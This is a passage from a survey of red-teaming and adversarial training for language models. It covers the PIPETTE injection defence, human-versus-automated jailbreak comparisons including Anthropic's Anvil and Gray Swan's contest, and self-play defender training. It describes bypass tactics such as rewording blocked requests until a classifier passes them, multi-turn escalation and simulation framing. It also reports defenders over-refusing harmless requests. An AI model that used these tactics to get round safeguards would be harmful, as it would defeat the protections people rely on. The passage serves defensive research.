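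The dictionary has to change as the attacker learns. If it stayed fixed, the attacker could find one new strategy and keep repeating it. If it covered only recent attacks, the attacker could return to earlier strategies. PIPETTE therefore rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps from all the records it has kept, adding new records only if they scored below 0.5 under the old dictionary.

With this reward, the explainability score on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. Training on PIPETTE's attacks also produced the most robust defender in all four settings. Across those settings, attackers succeeded on 15 of 160 tasks against defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks, compared with 33 for defenders trained on RL-Hammer's and 43 for those trained on PISmith's. The settings reuse the same 40 tasks, so these totals overstate the amount of independent evidence,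 but PIPETTE's advantage is more consistent than RL-Hammer's over PISmith.

Variety may not be the only reason for this result. PIPETTE also broke the most tasks in training, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-3.1-8B, and collected the most attacks, 8,299 and 2,112. At each step it made six attacks on each of 12 tasks, while the other two methods made 16 or 32 attacks on each of four tasks. Over 250 steps, that gave PIPETTE three times as many encounters with tasks. A fairer test would run PIPETTE with and without the coverage reward and train defenders on equal numbers of attacks.

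### The effect on ordinary tasks

Training on attacks often made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. The undefended Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks and Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2%. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, these rates fell to 49.5% and 15.5%. Reinforcement learning reduced them less, but Llama-3.1-8B still dropped to 29.9% with RL-Hammer's attacks and 25.8% with PISmith's. He et al. think this is partly because an agent gets zero reward both when it obeys an injection and when it ignores the injection but gives up on the user's task.

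PIPETTE's defender training is meant to correct this. The agent first learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether each planned action serves a goal that the user authorised. It then trains by reinforcement learning on a mix of attacked and clean tasks, with some reward for making these checks properly.

A further reward applies to each token the agent writes. During training the developer knows exactly where the injection is, so the model can score the same token twice, once after a note to ignore the injection (z⁺) and once after a note to obey it (z⁻). For token y_j, with H′ standing for everything the agent has read and written so far, the reward starts from

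$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\ln\frac{\pi(y_j\mid H',z^+)}{\pi(y_j\mid H',z^-)}$$

where π is the probability the model gives to the token. The ratio is positive for tokens that are more likely when the agent is ignoring the injection. This lets training discourage the steps that follow the attacker without also discouraging the rest of the work.

With the full method, Qwen3-4B finished 65.0% of ordinary tasks and Llama-3.1-8B finished 41.2%, both slightly more than before any training. An experiment on Qwen3-4B added the parts of the method one at a time. With only the basic reward, single attempts at the chat-formatting attack succeeded 3.6% of the time, down from 46.2% for the undefended model, and the agent finished 58 of 97 ordinary tasks. Adding the checks reduced attack success to 2.4% and brought the agent to 59 tasks. Adding the token reward reduced attack success to 1.4% and brought the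 agent to 63 tasks. The undefended model had finished 60, so the full method gained only three tasks, but there was no sign of the usual loss in ordinary performance.

The next table gives results for the complete system on the same 40 vulnerable tasks under the two adaptive searches. The last column instead uses the 97 ordinary tasks. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are rival defences that also change the model's weights. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model that OpenAI had already trained to prioritize the user's instructions over those in tool outputs.

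| Model and defence | TAP, up to 250 attempts | Evolutionary search, up to 248 attempts | User's task finished during evolutionary search | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
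| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% | 49.5% |

These reductions are large and did little harm to ordinary work, even allowing for a sample so small that each task counts for 2.5 percentage points. The share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B finished under attack fell, though, from 97.5% to 90.0%. Extra reasoning increased Qwen3-4B's token use by at most 16% in any group of tasks, and in one group token use fell by 28%.

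The attacker in both searches was a version of Qwen3.5-4B with its refusals removed, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. The low rates therefore show resistance to a small model with a few hundred attempts. No attacker in this study was trained against the finished defender. He and colleagues suspect that an attacker trained from the original model might succeed too rarely to learn. Yin, Jin and colleagues overcame this difficulty in other work by training in stages.

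### Estimating what a generator has yet to write

Even a perfect list of the techniques in a collection would leave out those that the attacker hasn't used yet. A method called the Good-Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much is missing. If N attacks include N₁ techniques that appear exactly once, the chance that the next attack will use an unseen technique is about

$$P_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

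A technique seen only once was new when it appeared. If a large sample still contains many such techniques, further attacks will probably include more new ones.

In an invented example, a developer sorts 1,000 attacks by technique and finds three techniques that appear only once. The estimate is 3/1,000, so about 0.3% of the generator's further attacks would use a technique not yet in the collection. Even at that low rate, the chance that another 1,000 attacks include at least one new technique is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three cases, and it would change if the developer divided the techniques more finely.

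The calculation assumes that the new attacks come from the same, unchanged generator. This is false for an attacker that is still training, because each update changes the attacks it tends to produce. Mode collapse makes the estimate especially misleading. If a generator always repeats one technique, no technique appears only once, so the estimate is zero and the collection looks complete.

For the same reason, the 0.3% figure can't be used to predict what another attacker would write. Half of the attacks from a stronger model or a skilled person might use a technique that is missing because the first generator can't write it or rarely tries. No statistic computed from the first generator's output can rule this out. The developer has to collect attacks from the other attacker and count how many use techniques that the first collection lacks.

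## Comparing automated attacks with those of skilled people

Developers have long treated skilled people as the standard for automated attackers to meet. In 2024, people clearly beat automated attacks. By late 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system was finding more severe jailbreaks than the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Automated attackers improved a great deal in between, but the conditions of the comparisons also changed, and they account for some of the advantage reported for each side.

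### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

For a fair comparison, automated and human attackers need the same target with the same safeguards switched on, the same definition of success, and an equally strict judge. They should also get the same feedback, since an attacker who sees a score after every attempt learns more than one who sees only a refusal.

Limits on queries and limits on time are different, because a person may spend an hour thinking and send ten messages, while a program sends thousands. Suppose a person succeeds on 5% of attempts and makes 20 per case, and a program succeeds on 1% and makes 500. If the attempts are independent, the person breaks 64% of cases and the program 99%, even though the person is five times as likely to succeed on each attempt. A developer who bans accounts after a few suspicious messages should worry more about the person, and one who can't detect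 repeated attempts should worry more about the program. Reporting success rates at several numbers of attempts would show both risks.

Skill and pay are the hardest conditions to match. Experts are more skilled than curious visitors to a website, and they try harder when there is a prize. The choice of human standard also matters, because beating the average person in a crowd is much easier than beating the crowd's best attack, which is the one a developer has to worry about.

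### Experts with a chat window

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested four defences against expert red-teamers and six automated attacks. The red-teamers worked through a chat interface like ChatGPT's and succeeded markedly more often than the automated attacks. They also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove such knowledge. Their successful jailbreaks make up a public collection of 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 per conversation.

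The people had the advantage of attacking over several turns. They could start with a harmless question, read the answer and move a little closer to a harmful request each time. Few automated methods at the time worked this way, and developers mostly tested defences against single messages. The study is therefore strong evidence that defences tested on single messages could fail in conversation, but weaker evidence that people were better at conversational attacks than a model would have been, since hardly any models had been set up to try.

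Automated attackers now hold such conversations routinely, including the small one that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained.

### Volunteers who wrote scripts

A much larger data set seemed to favour automation. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed activity on Crucible, a free site where visitors try to make language models break their rules, often by revealing a secret. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried with automation and 47.6% of those they tried without it.

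These percentages count each user-challenge pair once, however many attempts the user made. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. "Automated" means that a program sent the messages. Some programs tried variations by brute force, and they didn't have to use a language model to write them. The comparison is therefore mainly between people who wrote scripts and people who typed their messages by hand.

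Mulla and colleagues had to infer who had used a script. They classed a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. For less obvious cases, they used a classifier based mostly on the number of requests, the spread of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing. They then used two language models to review the sessions that looked automated. The models' classifications often differed, with Claude 3.7 identifying 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o 881. Mulla and colleagues counted a session as automated if either model did, and they acknowledge that this probably included some manual ones.

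Users chose their own methods, and someone who writes a script for a puzzle probably has more skill and determination than a typical visitor. Only 347 of about 6,600 user-challenge pairs involved any automation. The manual group included everyone who sent a few messages and left. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer across the whole site, and 41.1% never solved a challenge. In more than half of the "automated" pairs, the user had also worked by hand, and these pairs counted as automated whichever method had solved the challenge.

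Automated sessions also contained far more attempts than manual ones. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 and 8.0. The first average can't cover all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain more attempts than the whole data set. Subtracting the manual attempts from the data set's total still leaves about 72 per automated session. If attempts were independent and each had a 1.97% chance of success, a session of 8 would solve a challenge 15% of the time and a session of 72 would solve it 76% of the time. Extra attempts alone could therefore produce a bigger difference than the one on Crucible.

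Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the mix of challenges doesn't explain the result. But many of those comparisons involve only a few scripts. On the challenge with the lowest success rate per attempt, which drew 55,201 attempts, automated users had a success rate of 6%, only slightly higher than the 4% for manual users.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues describe manual work as 5.2 times faster, though these medians give nearly eight. Much of this difference comes from which challenges each group solved. Users don't bother to write a script when a few messages are enough, so they solve many easy challenges quickly by hand and save automation for the hard ones. The times also run from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including breaks. Someone who failed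 by hand, spent an evening writing a program and solved the challenge the next day would count as a very slow automated success. The manual median leaves out attempts that never succeeded.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising ideas and let programs explore variations on them. This advice is sensible, but their figures don't test it. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. Combining them may look worse because people turned to scripts after getting stuck.

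### A contest with prizes

The public prompt injection contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 gives a better idea of what motivated people can do, but it included no automated attacks for comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The prize money was about 15 cents per attempt.

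Contestants attacked agents in 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved software tools, 15 writing code and 8 operating a computer through its screen. In each, they controlled one piece of material the agent would read. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user no sign in its final reply that anything had gone wrong. In one scenario, the goal was to make an agent sorting a mailbox mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

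The conditions favoured the attackers. Contestants could read the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. The organisers asked companies to turn off the filters that normally protect some of the models, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents were to a single planted message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

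The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Even with a 0.5% success rate, about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 were enough to break it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end of the three weeks, so the contestants had not run out of attacks to find.

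A few contestants had an outsized effect. One submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An automated attacker could have far outperformed the average contestant without ever finding that idea.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on weaker models 25% to 64% of the time. They worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time and never on Opus 4.5.

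These differences are large, but only 44 of the attacks came from Opus 4.5. Those 44 may come mostly from the easiest scenarios or the most skilled contestants, either of which would help them work on other models. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which inflates the apparent transfer. Even so, the pattern resembles what *It's a TRAP!* found with web agents.

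*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of Gray Swan's contest up to August 2026, along with a three-week public bounty for injections against agents in software that companies deploy. The bounty removes some of the first contest's artificial conditions, though the attackers still know they have permission to attack.

### Replaying old human prompts

Live contests are expensive, so some studies use prompts from old collections to represent human attackers. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) did this in *AutoRed* when they tested their own automated method. For that method, they prompted Mistral Large, chosen for its relatively weak safety training, to write harmful requests from the viewpoint of invented people such as engineers and pharmacists. A second model predicted how many of six small models would give a harmful answer to each request, and requests with low scores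 went back for rewriting. The 820 requests predicted to work on all six models formed the hard set, and the 6,342 predicted to work on five formed the medium set.

On eight larger models from 2024, *AutoRed*'s prompts succeeded between 29% and 84% of the time. Prompts from four collections that Diao and colleagues class as human red-teaming succeeded less than 8% of the time on every model. No person took part in the test, so it doesn't show how well people do when they can read the target's answer to a prompt and try something else, as they do in practice.

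The old prompts were also mostly undisguised. When Diao and colleagues asked the models only whether a prompt might lead to an unsafe answer, the models flagged between 76% and 100% of each human collection. A skilled attacker wouldn't send such an obvious request to a modern model and then give up. Old prompts are also at a disadvantage because developers may have included public collections in their training data, as Diao and colleagues point out.

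Selection made the comparison less equal still. *AutoRed* kept only the prompts that its predictor expected to work on at least five of the small models, but the human collections received no such filtering. The injection contest gives an idea of how much this can matter. Contestants succeeded on 8.5% of their attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but replaying the selected successful attacks worked 45% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 the rates were 0.5% and 2.5%. Selection raised the measured strength of human attacks about fivefold in both cases. (Each replay included some attacks that had originally worked on the same model.)

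Public collections can even select for weak attacks. Gray Swan's contest shared attack data privately with developers and government institutes, but the examples it released publicly were 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. This was a sensible precaution, but a researcher who replayed those attacks against a closed model would see them all fail and might conclude that the contestants were unskilled.

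*AutoRed*'s success rate may also overstate how often its prompts drew harmful answers. When asked to judge the hard prompts, DeepSeek's model flagged only 7.8% as potentially unsafe. Diao and colleagues think this is because the professional framing hides the harm. But some of the requests may not have been very harmful, which would also explain why models answered them. A single automated judge, Llama Guard 2, decided whether the answers were harmful, so its mistakes could make the success rate too high.

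*AutoRed* shows that prompts selected on small models can work on much larger ones. Its hard prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 82% of the time. Training Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of the medium prompts and 7,000 ordinary ones cut the hard prompts' success rate from 70.4% to 0.4%. The success rate of another automated method fell from 44.6% to 19.4%. Neither test involved a live human attacker, so the trained model's resistance to one is unknown.

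### Anvil against paid testers

Anthropic has gone further than most in comparing automated attacks with those of people on the same targets. According to its *Previous goals*, the company set out in February 2026 to build an automated method that could match the combined work of all participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find serious jailbreaks. The method would succeed if its findings on chemical and biological weapons were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the participants. Anthropic was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, and marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026.

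Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* announced the main result on 19 October. Between 20 April and 11 September, the company had run bounties for attacks on the classifiers that screen requests about biological weapons. The automated system attacked three generations of these classifiers with the same eight questions, which gave 24 comparisons with the best human submission. It won 23 and tied one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

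Anthropic published a fuller account in November and named the system Anvil. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), summarised it on 13 November. Anvil runs many separate copies of Claude in parallel, and each adjusts its attack according to the target's replies. The researchers can supply starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or putting it in another language. The main comparisons with people were as follows:

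| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 24 question-classifier pairs | Best submission to the bounties | More severe jailbreak in 23 pairs, equal in one |
| Hacking, 24 task-model pairs | 22 pairs tried, 11 successes reported, 2 within the rules | 24 successes, each within 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Leaks of hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

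The biology test meets several conditions of a fair comparison. Both sides worked on the same questions, and the best human submission is a demanding standard. With the same number of requests, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average, so its advantage didn't come only from sending more requests. Anvil's three universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work on many questions with small changes, also beat the two best human ones on both average and worst-case severity.

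Other conditions were less equal. The 24 comparisons reuse eight questions, and Anthropic both designed the test and judged the result. In one of the biology bounties, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, roughly the work of one and a half full-time employees. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three. Anthropic eventually wants to stay ahead of large, state-sponsored teams, and outperforming a human effort of this size doesn't show that Anvil can outperform those teams. Comparing elapsed days also doesn't show how much computing Anvil used, because its copies work at the same time.

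Anvil may also have had better feedback than the human testers. It includes tools for checking how a classifier scores a request, and an ordinary outsider can't see those scores. If the human testers couldn't see them either, some of Anvil's lead came from better information. Anthropic's previous automated system lacked such tools and completed 75 of 124 hacking tasks, while Anvil completed 118 on a similar budget.

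The hacking comparison depends heavily on the definition of success. Outside experts reported breaking 11 of the 22 pairs they tried, but in nine of these they had used a second model with weak safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's rules required the protected model to carry out every step itself. That rule makes sense for measuring the model's safeguards, and without it Anvil's own Claude could have done the hacking. But a real attacker has no reason to follow it, so combining models may be a practical threat even though it doesn't count as a jailbreak of the target.

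In the hidden-reasoning test, the attackers tried to make a model reveal reasoning that it normally keeps from users. Anvil needed 1/235 as many requests as the experts to get its first substantial leak. That ratio compares only one leak from each side, and the number of requests before a first leak varies a lot by chance. If each side had a constant chance of success on every request, the result would be consistent with the experts needing, on average, anywhere from about 6 to 9,000 times as many requests as Anvil.

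Later results make a large advantage for automated attacks more credible. Anvil succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks within the number of requests that the experts needed for their first leak. It was faster and covered more tasks, but its worst leaks were about as severe as the experts' worst.

The experts almost certainly used automation too. They took a little over 27 hours to find that first leak, according to 智东西. If they sent the 102,200 requests in that time, they averaged about one per second, much faster than anyone can type. If so, the contest was between a system in which Claude chose each step and experts who directed their own scripts.

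These results don't show that a weak model can match skilled people. Anvil's targets included Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and its attacker was also a Claude model, with its safeguards off. When Anthropic turned the safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of the attack sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Anvil was generally more successful when it used a more capable Claude model, which is consistent with the capability-gap results of Panfilov and colleagues. Outsiders who have to use a weaker model, or one that refuses to attack, can't expect the same performance. OpenAI has also compared its trained attacker, GPT-Red, with human attackers.

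### What people still add

People still found a wider range of attacks than Anvil did. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of biology attacks from both into 54 kinds of strategy. The human samples included 48 of these and Anvil's included 36. Both used 30 of the strategies, while 18 appeared only in the human samples and 6 only in Anvil's.

The count is rough because a strategy missing from a sample may still occur elsewhere in the records, and Claude could have split or merged strategies differently. Many people with different backgrounds are also likely to produce more variety than copies of one model. But that variety is a reason for developers to include people when collecting training attacks.

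Anvil usually carried out shared strategies better than people did, with a higher average score on 21 of the 30. The strategies that only people had used had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil had used. The human-only strategies could be more dangerous than their scores suggest, because Anvil might carry them out better too.

Persistence explains some of this skill. Anvil often reworded or translated a blocked request until the classifier let it through, then moved on to the next part of the task. More than 84% of its sessions in the hacking tests included at least five such probes in a row. Few people would keep that up for the roughly 2,800 messages Anvil needed, on average, for each task in the hardest set of hacking tasks.

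Automation also makes it practical to repeat a test whenever the defence changes. To test for leaks of hidden reasoning, Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. The library cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours while still ranking versions of the safeguards in the same order. As Anthropic updated the classifiers, the number of requests Anvil needed to get substantial leaks in half the sessions rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1.

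Real users remain a useful check on such tests. Over the same series of updates, the share of replayed static attacks that got past the classifiers fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Anthropic changed other safeguards during this period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to Anvil. The Opus 5 results also show that replayed attacks can succeed far less often than people do.

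People can also find faults in a defence's design, beyond gaps in what it recognises. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests by the American and British government AI institutes. One discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to remove a whole class of weakness instead of patching a single exploit. The testers also found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences, including some that broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. They built automated systems to refine their attacks, so the work was not purely manual.

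People still mostly choose what to attack. Gray Swan and its partners decided which 41 situations contestants would face, what the agent would be doing and what would count as harm. Anvil took its eight biology questions from the bounty. An automated attacker can search such a scenario thoroughly, but if nobody has thought of a particular way to misuse the agent, there may be no scenario that covers it. The experts who brought in a second model on the hacking tasks broke the rules of the existing scenario, but in effect they proposed a new one.

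A developer with a weaker attacker has even more reason to use people this way, because its model will probably miss more strategies than Anvil did. The 18 strategies that only people used would be good starting points for an automated attacker. If the attacker made them much more effective, the developer could train on attacks that neither people nor the model had produced alone.

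## Training the defender: fixed attack sets and attackers that keep learning

A developer who has collected working attacks still has to decide how the defender should learn from them, how many harmless tasks to include in training, and whether the attacker should keep learning as the defender improves. Using an attacker that stops learning takes fewer resources, but the defender may soon resist everything it writes while remaining vulnerable to other attacks.

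### Imitation or reinforcement learning

Imitation is the supervised fine-tuning that He and colleagues used on their defenders. If y* is a good response to an input x that contains attack a, training lowers

$$-\ln \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x+a)$$

where π_θ is the probability that the defender gives to the response.

In reinforcement learning, the defender writes its own response y, a judge scores it, and training raises

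$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x+a,\,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here R is the judge's score, and the last term limits how far the defender moves from its starting model, as it did for attackers.

With reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't have to find a good response to every attack, but the method can only reinforce good responses that the defender already produces sometimes. If an attack works 99% of the time and the defender attempts the task eight times, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time, leaving nothing to reinforce. Imitation still works in that case because the good response comes from another source. A defender that always resists a weak attack also can't learn anything more from it through reinforcement. In the tests by He and colleagues, imitation stopped more attacks than reinforcement learning but reduced the agents'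 ordinary ability more. PIPETTE's full training method avoided that loss of ability.

### The share of harmless requests

A defender that trains only on harmful requests can earn full marks by refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, guarded against this by making half of their 26,000 training requests harmless. Part of the defender's reward is +r for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and −r for the opposite. If a share h of the requests is harmful, a defender that refuses them all earns on average

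$$rh-r(1-h)=r(2h-1)$$

A defender that always decides correctly earns r per request. One that refuses everything earns 2r(1 − h) less, where h is the share of requests that are harmful. That gap is r when harmful and harmless requests are equally common, but only 0.2r when one request in ten is harmless, so the defender then gains much less from telling them apart.

The harmless requests also have to be difficult, because if they look innocent, the defender can score well by learning to refuse anything suspicious. In Liu and colleagues' method, the attacker therefore rewrites harmless requests to look dangerous and earns a reward when the defender refuses them. A weak attacker may be poor at disguising harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

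When the self-play defender was trained only to resist attacks and answer harmless requests, its answers to everyday requests got much worse, as the results below show. Liu and colleagues restored their quality by also training the model to imitate 30,000 responses it had written before safety training.

### MART's repeated rounds

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained the attacker and defender in alternating rounds. Both started as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which the researchers had trained to follow instructions but had given little safety training. People wrote roughly 2,400 harmful prompts to start the process and test the result.

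In each round, the attacker reads a prompt that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones. The defender answers them, and two reward models score each answer for safety and for helpfulness. The attacker then trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the defender trains on its own answers that scored well on both measures. In the first round the defender gave too few such answers, so Ge and colleagues got more by putting a warning about unsafe requests in front of the prompts.

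The figures below show the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to the safety reward model:

| Test prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, same source as the training prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Human-written, from an Anthropic collection | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New attacks written in that round | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

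In the second round, the defender improved by about a third on both fixed sets, but the attacker kept up, and its new attacks worked slightly more often than before. Its success rate then fell, and Ge and colleagues stopped at the fourth round because too few attacks worked to provide enough training data for a fifth. They suspected that further progress would need other attack methods or people. The falling success rate could mean that the defender had become robust or that this particular attacker could no longer find new kinds of attack, and the last row of the table doesn't show which.

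The reward model's scores also overstated the improvement. The same scores had been used to select the training data, so the defender could learn to score well without becoming equally safe. Unsafe answers to the first set of prompts fell by 85% according to the reward model, but human ratings showed a fall from 17.2% to 8.0%, or a little over half.

Ge and colleagues also tried attackers that did not learn. A model that was only shown examples of successful attacks, with its weights unchanged, wrote the least effective attacks and improved the defender least. Nonsense suffixes found by gradient search were the most effective attacks in the first round, but they became much less effective as soon as the defender had trained on some of them, probably because their odd appearance made them easy to recognise.

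### Self-play in a single model

When the attacker and defender train in alternating rounds, each trains against an outdated opponent. In self-play, both learn at every step. Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model for both roles. The model rewrites a request as an attack and answers it in a separate turn, and training updates the model's weights using both results. The model can reason privately in each role, so the defender never sees the attacker's plan.

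Liu and colleagues support the approach with a theorem about zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The theorem assumes that the defender's reward is negative for an unsafe response and zero for a plain refusal. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, every response is then safe, at least as scored by the reward model. If any prompt still drew an unsafe response, the attacker would send it and the defender's reward would be negative. The defender could then do better by refusing that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

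The argument requires an attacker that can find any prompt that works. A real attacker may stop improving because it can't find new attacks, and training then settles while the defender still has weaknesses. This gap between the average and the worst case limits all adversarial training, and self-play narrows it only as far as the attacker's ability allows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

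Their experiments compare self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. These results are for Qwen2.5-14B. The last column gives the length-adjusted share of everyday requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4o's.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | HarmBench attacks that worked | DAN attacks that worked | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
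|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary responses | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary responses | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play produced a clearly more robust defender than fixed attacks did when neither method's training included ordinary responses. Adding ordinary responses restored the quality of everyday answers but reduced the gain in robustness, and on DAN self-play no longer had an advantage. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon became almost perfectly safe against them, so its training scores did not show how well it would resist other attacks.

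A learning defender also kept the attacks varied. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the attacks using a list of 35 tactics. When the attacker trained against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Self-play took 44% to 48% more training time than training on fixed attacks.

How well the defence held up depended on the new attacker. PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell by half, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which uses GPT-4o to plan conversations of several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. GPT-4o is more capable than the model that wrote the training attacks, but self-play had also trained the defender only on single messages. Either difference could explain the small improvement.

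### Separate models for attacker and defender

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that one model should not be both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender, and training shared weights toward opposite goals may interfere with both. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. Its small attacker produced a more robust defender than either of the defenders trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

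AdvGame also avoids a zero-sum game. If the attacker wins whenever the defender answers badly, it can win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which teaches the defender nothing about safety. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender gives a coherent answer that helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker therefore has to make one kind of request look like the other.

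The judge compares two responses and picks the better one, because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at giving each a score. The defender then trains on the pair with a loss called direct preference optimization:

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

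Here x is the attack, y_w the preferred response and y_l the other one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the defender, compared with the reference model π_ref, becomes more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the other. The attacker learns the same way from pairs of attacks.

Paulus and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B defenders with several adaptive attacks on HarmBench requests. GCG is the gradient search that produces nonsense suffixes. In the last column, AdvGame's own attacker had ten attempts at each request.

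| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's defender did far better against attacks written in ordinary language, the kind its attacker had produced in training. It did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG. As with image classifiers, the defence was strongest when the test attacks resembled those used in training.

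The method had a worse side effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The defender answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8%, so some of its resistance came from over-refusal. Self-RedTeam's Llama defender was almost as cautious, answering 72.8%.

The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that separate models are better. Paulus and colleagues did test some of the differences by changing one part of AdvGame at a time. The figures are success rates on fixed attacks against Qwen2.5-7B:

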